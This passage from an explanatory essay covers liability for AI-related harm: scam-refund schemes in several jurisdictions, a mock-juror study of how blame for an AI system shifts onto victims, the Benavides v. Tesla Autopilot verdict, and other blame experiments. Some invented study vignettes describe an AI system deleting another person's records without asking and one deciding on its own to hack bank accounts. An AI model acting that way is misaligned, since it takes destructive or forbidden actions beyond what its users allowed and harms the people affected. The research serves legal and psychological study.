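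European Union negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in the same month. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as the bank, if the customer reported the fraud to the police and the bank. A bank that lacked proper fraud checks would also have to cover the resulting losses. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank that refunded the victim. These rules do not apply yet, because a transition period follows their formal adoption.

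The pensioner's £5,000 would meet a different fate under each scheme.

| Scheme | What makes a company pay | Who can be made to pay | Would the pensioner get her money back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | A qualifying fraud, with no need to show fault | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Yes, less an excess of up to £100 |
| Singapore | Breach of a listed duty | The bank, or else the telephone company | No, because she made the payment herself |
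| Australia | Failure to take reasonable steps against scams | Banks, telephone companies and platforms, once designated | Only if one of them failed in its duties |
| European Union (agreed, not yet in force) | A criminal posing as the customer's bank, or a bank without proper checks | The bank, which may recover the money from a platform | Only if her bank lacked proper checks, because the criminal posed as her daughter |

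Britain's rule is the most generous of the four to the deceived customer, and the only one under which the companies' conduct doesn't matter. The other three require a breach of some kind, so they can cover more industries. It would be hard to justify charging a telephone company for every fraud that involved a call, but easy if it had delivered a message it should have blocked.

### Why the results say little about AI developers

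None of the four schemes makes a company pay for training a model. Google or Meta might have to pay under the European or Australian rules for a fraudulent advert they carried, but not for software that a criminal used to write it. Australia comes closest to making model developers pay, because its minister can extend its scheme to more industries.

The British results show that a company can quickly reduce a kind of loss it had never paid for once it has to pay, even though nobody has found it careless. The same may not hold for the makers of voice-cloning tools, because the rule relies on features of banking that AI lacks. Every bank transfer leaves a record of the two firms involved and the exact sum, so nobody has to investigate whom to charge. A phone call made with a cloned voice leaves no such record, and often no recording. Regulators license every payment firm and can make it contribute,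 whereas a criminal can clone a voice with free software that no company controls.

A bank can also stop a suspicious payment before the money leaves. A developer sees at most a request to copy a voice, and usually doesn't know who will hear the copy or why. Commercial cloning services are better placed than other developers because they have customer accounts and could record what each customer made. A legislature that wanted to apply the British approach to AI would have to start with these services, and would probably have to limit it to frauds where investigators could trace the clip to a particular service.

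## How jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved

Without a scheme like Britain's, the victim of a fraud or an AI error usually has to prove that somebody was at fault. In the United States, a jury often decides this and, under comparative fault, assigns each party a percentage of the blame. Jurors cannot assign a percentage to an AI system, but they may still think it was partly to blame, and then they have to assign its share to others. Real verdicts do not show who receives that share, because the AI system never appears on the verdict form.

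### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested this on 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

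Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. (Because one company played both roles, the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.)

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, including the company's AI system, and posts recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without ringing her. Nobody can tell which tool made that recording.
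- **Weight-loss plan:** A man follows an AI-written diet and his friend's advice to fast as well. He ignores the AI system's warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains the system on it, strangers retrieve long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
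- **Data loss:** Two business owners share a server. One asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes older records to free up space, without asking. Most of them belong to the other owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants in the experiment first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. After being told that an AI system cannot bear fault, they divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned the legal rules that turn percentages into money and answered once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. They could see their earlier answers throughout, so forgetting does not explain the changes they made.

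In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40 per cent of answers about the leaked manuscript and the lost data, where the system had done something nobody asked for. The figure was about 16 per cent for the fake kidnapping, even though no evidence tied the company's tool to the recording, and about 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan. How strongly participants believed that everyday AI systems could plan or feel pain had little to do with how much they blamed the system.

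Participants differed on whether the system acted independently. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". California's AB 316 stops defendants from making a similar argument. Another participant also blamed the system, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

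Participants were more consistent in ranking the parties than in deciding how much fault to give each one. They had answered questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When their answers counted more heavily against one party than another, they gave that party at least as much of the fault 84 per cent of the time. When their answers about two parties were identical, the two shares were within 10 percentage points of each other ($10,000 on a $100,000 loss) only 37 per cent of the time.

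### Blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 answers that had blamed the system.

That measure also counts participants who simply scaled up the remaining shares to total 100. After allowing for this, the researchers still found leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). Three participants illustrate the difference. Each first assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system. Their second answers had very different consequences for the author, who had lost $100,000.

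| Second answer (author / company / editor) | What happened to the AI system's 15% | Author's award under comparative fault | Paid if the editor has no money and the company owes only its own share | Paid if the company must cover the whole award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 55 / 35 | The company took all of it | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | All three shares grew in proportion | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
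| 25 / 30 / 45 | It went to the author and the editor, with 10 points of the company's own share | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the last row, the author's share of fault rose from 10 to 25 per cent although no fact about him had changed. The increase cost him $15,000.

The 73 per cent figure is alarming only if the company should take all of the AI system's share of the fault, as an employer does for its staff. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for this view but do not commit to it. I find the 27 per cent figure more informative, because it counts people who became harsher on the victim or the user relative to the company. But some of them may have just had second thoughts. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without being told that AI systems cannot bear fault.

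### Joint and several liability

Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, who can then try to recover the others' shares. English law generally applies joint and several liability, while American states vary. The last two columns of the table show the difference. If the editor has no money, the author in the bottom row gets $30,000 under proportionate liability and $75,000 under joint and several liability.

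The rule therefore protects victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, because the court deducts their share before anyone pays. In 23 of the 97 answers, all the shifted blame went to the victim.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislatures apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and so contributes to a single injury. They point to Nevada and Oregon, which normally use proportionate liability but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

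The obvious objection is that a company 1 per cent at fault could end up paying the share of a user who was 99 per cent at fault. The researchers accept that this might burden small developers. It could also hurt users, since a freelance editor with some savings might have to cover a bankrupt start-up's share. But somebody has to bear an insolvent party's share, and if the victim did nothing wrong, it seems fairer for a careless defendant to bear it. This argument is weaker when the victim was more careless than the defendant who can pay.

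### Rules with a threshold

Under some American rules, the payment changes abruptly when a party's share of fault reaches a certain percentage. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still applies, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Many states bar victims from recovering if their fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent, and some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

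These rules can greatly affect how much victims of deepfakes recover. In the fake kidnapping, participants gave the couple roughly a fifth of the fault on average, mainly because the husband could have called his wife. The couple would lose about $20,000 of the $100,000 under comparative fault and all of it in Maryland.

Jurors who know about a threshold might adjust their findings to get the result they want. To test this, the researchers taught two thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold before the third phase, and taught the rest only rules without one. Few people moved across a threshold. Those who had learned the rule did so in 10 of 258 answers (3.9 per cent), and those who had not did so in 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent).

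Participants who moved a party's fault across a legal threshold did not mention the money when they explained their decisions. One raised the company's fault over the manuscript from 10 to 51 per cent, the point at which it would owe the whole award. The participant assumed that the company had led the editor to think the novel would be safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for him to recover, and gave the same reasons as before.

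Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a company pay. I am more cautious. Many answers were far from any threshold, and the estimate for the 51 per cent rule is compatible with anything from a slight fall in findings that favour the victim to a rise of about 15 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where that would bar any payment. States differ in other ways, so the rule may not be the cause. But a juror who has watched an injured person testify has more reason to adjust the percentages than someone reading about "Mr. V" online.

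### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial.

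In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. The jurors set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million. If Florida still applied joint and several liability in such cases, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the whole $129 million, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

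The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million, nearly twice the full compensation. Punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct, so the court does not reduce them by the other party's share of the fault. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, monitored drivers' attention more closely, and chosen a less misleading name. Business groups supporting Tesla replied in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was overriding the safety features by pressing the accelerator. That reply addresses whether the car could have stopped itself, but it is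 a weaker answer to the complaint about the name, since a driver who trusts the system too much is more likely to look for his phone.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states an injured driver who was 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, and that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Tesla's third of the fault cost it so much partly because the victims were bystanders.

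The appeal is largely about the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This does not follow, because fault percentages compare each party's contribution to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was. A company can be grossly careless even if someone else was more careless. The Chamber's argument that Florida law rules out punitive damages for products that meet industry standards is more serious, because it would defeat the award however the jury divided fault.

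The size of the award is a separate dispute. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cap it at three times the compensation that Tesla itself owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would cut the award to about $128 million. If the court instead based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, the award would already be under it.

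The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled.

Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, was also distracted by a phone, and she alone faced criminal charges. In McGee's case, a civil jury could blame both the driver and the company, and it did not put all the blame on him. The verdict form had no line for Autopilot, though, so it is unclear whether jurors blamed the software itself or, if they did, whose percentage that blame increased.

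### Other experiments on blaming people and machines

Psychologists have found conflicting results on whether people blame a machine or the person working with it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a user who tells an AI system to make money. When the system decided by itself to hack bank accounts, participants rated its blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the system's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

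*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants were told about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but not which member had caused it. They held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine themselves as the human. They seemed to see the AI system as following its instructions and the human as free to object.

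These two findings are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's story made it clear who chose the crime, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause open. When the cause is unclear, people apparently assume that the human had the real choice. In a trial, the lawyers would argue about who had that choice.

Studies of driving are harder to reconcile. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control of a car and both made a mistake. A 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviewed earlier research and concluded that people mostly blame AI systems more than simple machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans.

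Blame also depends on how a story describes the technology. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI system that chose to hack as two parts, a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer that had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's blame ratings but hardly changed the AI system's. A user's lawyer would therefore benefit from discussing the developer and the parts of the system, and a developer's lawyer from keeping the story simple.

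People who supervise AI systems can feel responsible even when they have few options. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants felt less responsible when the system left them one option than when it left them two, four or six, but they felt no more responsible with six than with two. If this holds outside the laboratory, an employee who can only approve or reject may feel as responsible as one with real control.

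How much people blame a party also doesn't always match how much they think it should pay. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused but expected developers to pay more. A juror who assigns percentages of fault has to express both opinions in one number for each party.

### What mock juries leave out

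The participants in these experiments answered alone. Real jurors deliberate and usually have to agree, so a single juror who wants to blame the software may persuade the others or give way. The experiments are therefore a better measure of the opinions people might hold before deliberation than of the verdicts they would reach.

Participants also read short, undisputed stories, and Nguyen and colleagues supplied one-line summaries of what each party could have done. Real jurors have to decide what happened from incomplete evidence. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs suggested at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, which may help to explain the $200 million. None of the four invented cases included such an accusation. Electrek reported that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for telling the plaintiffs that some of this data did not exist.

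Nguyen and colleagues' participants had degrees, had taken part in many online studies, and had to pass a test on the legal definition of fault before starting. A typical jury would probably understand the instructions less well. It could also assign percentages less consistently, and these were already the least consistent part of the participants' answers.

Few disputes reach a jury. McGee settled, as did the companies in the Character.AI case. In England, judges decide almost all civil claims without a jury and must give reasons that an appeal court can examine, so a judge who moved an AI system's share of the fault to the victim would have to explain why.
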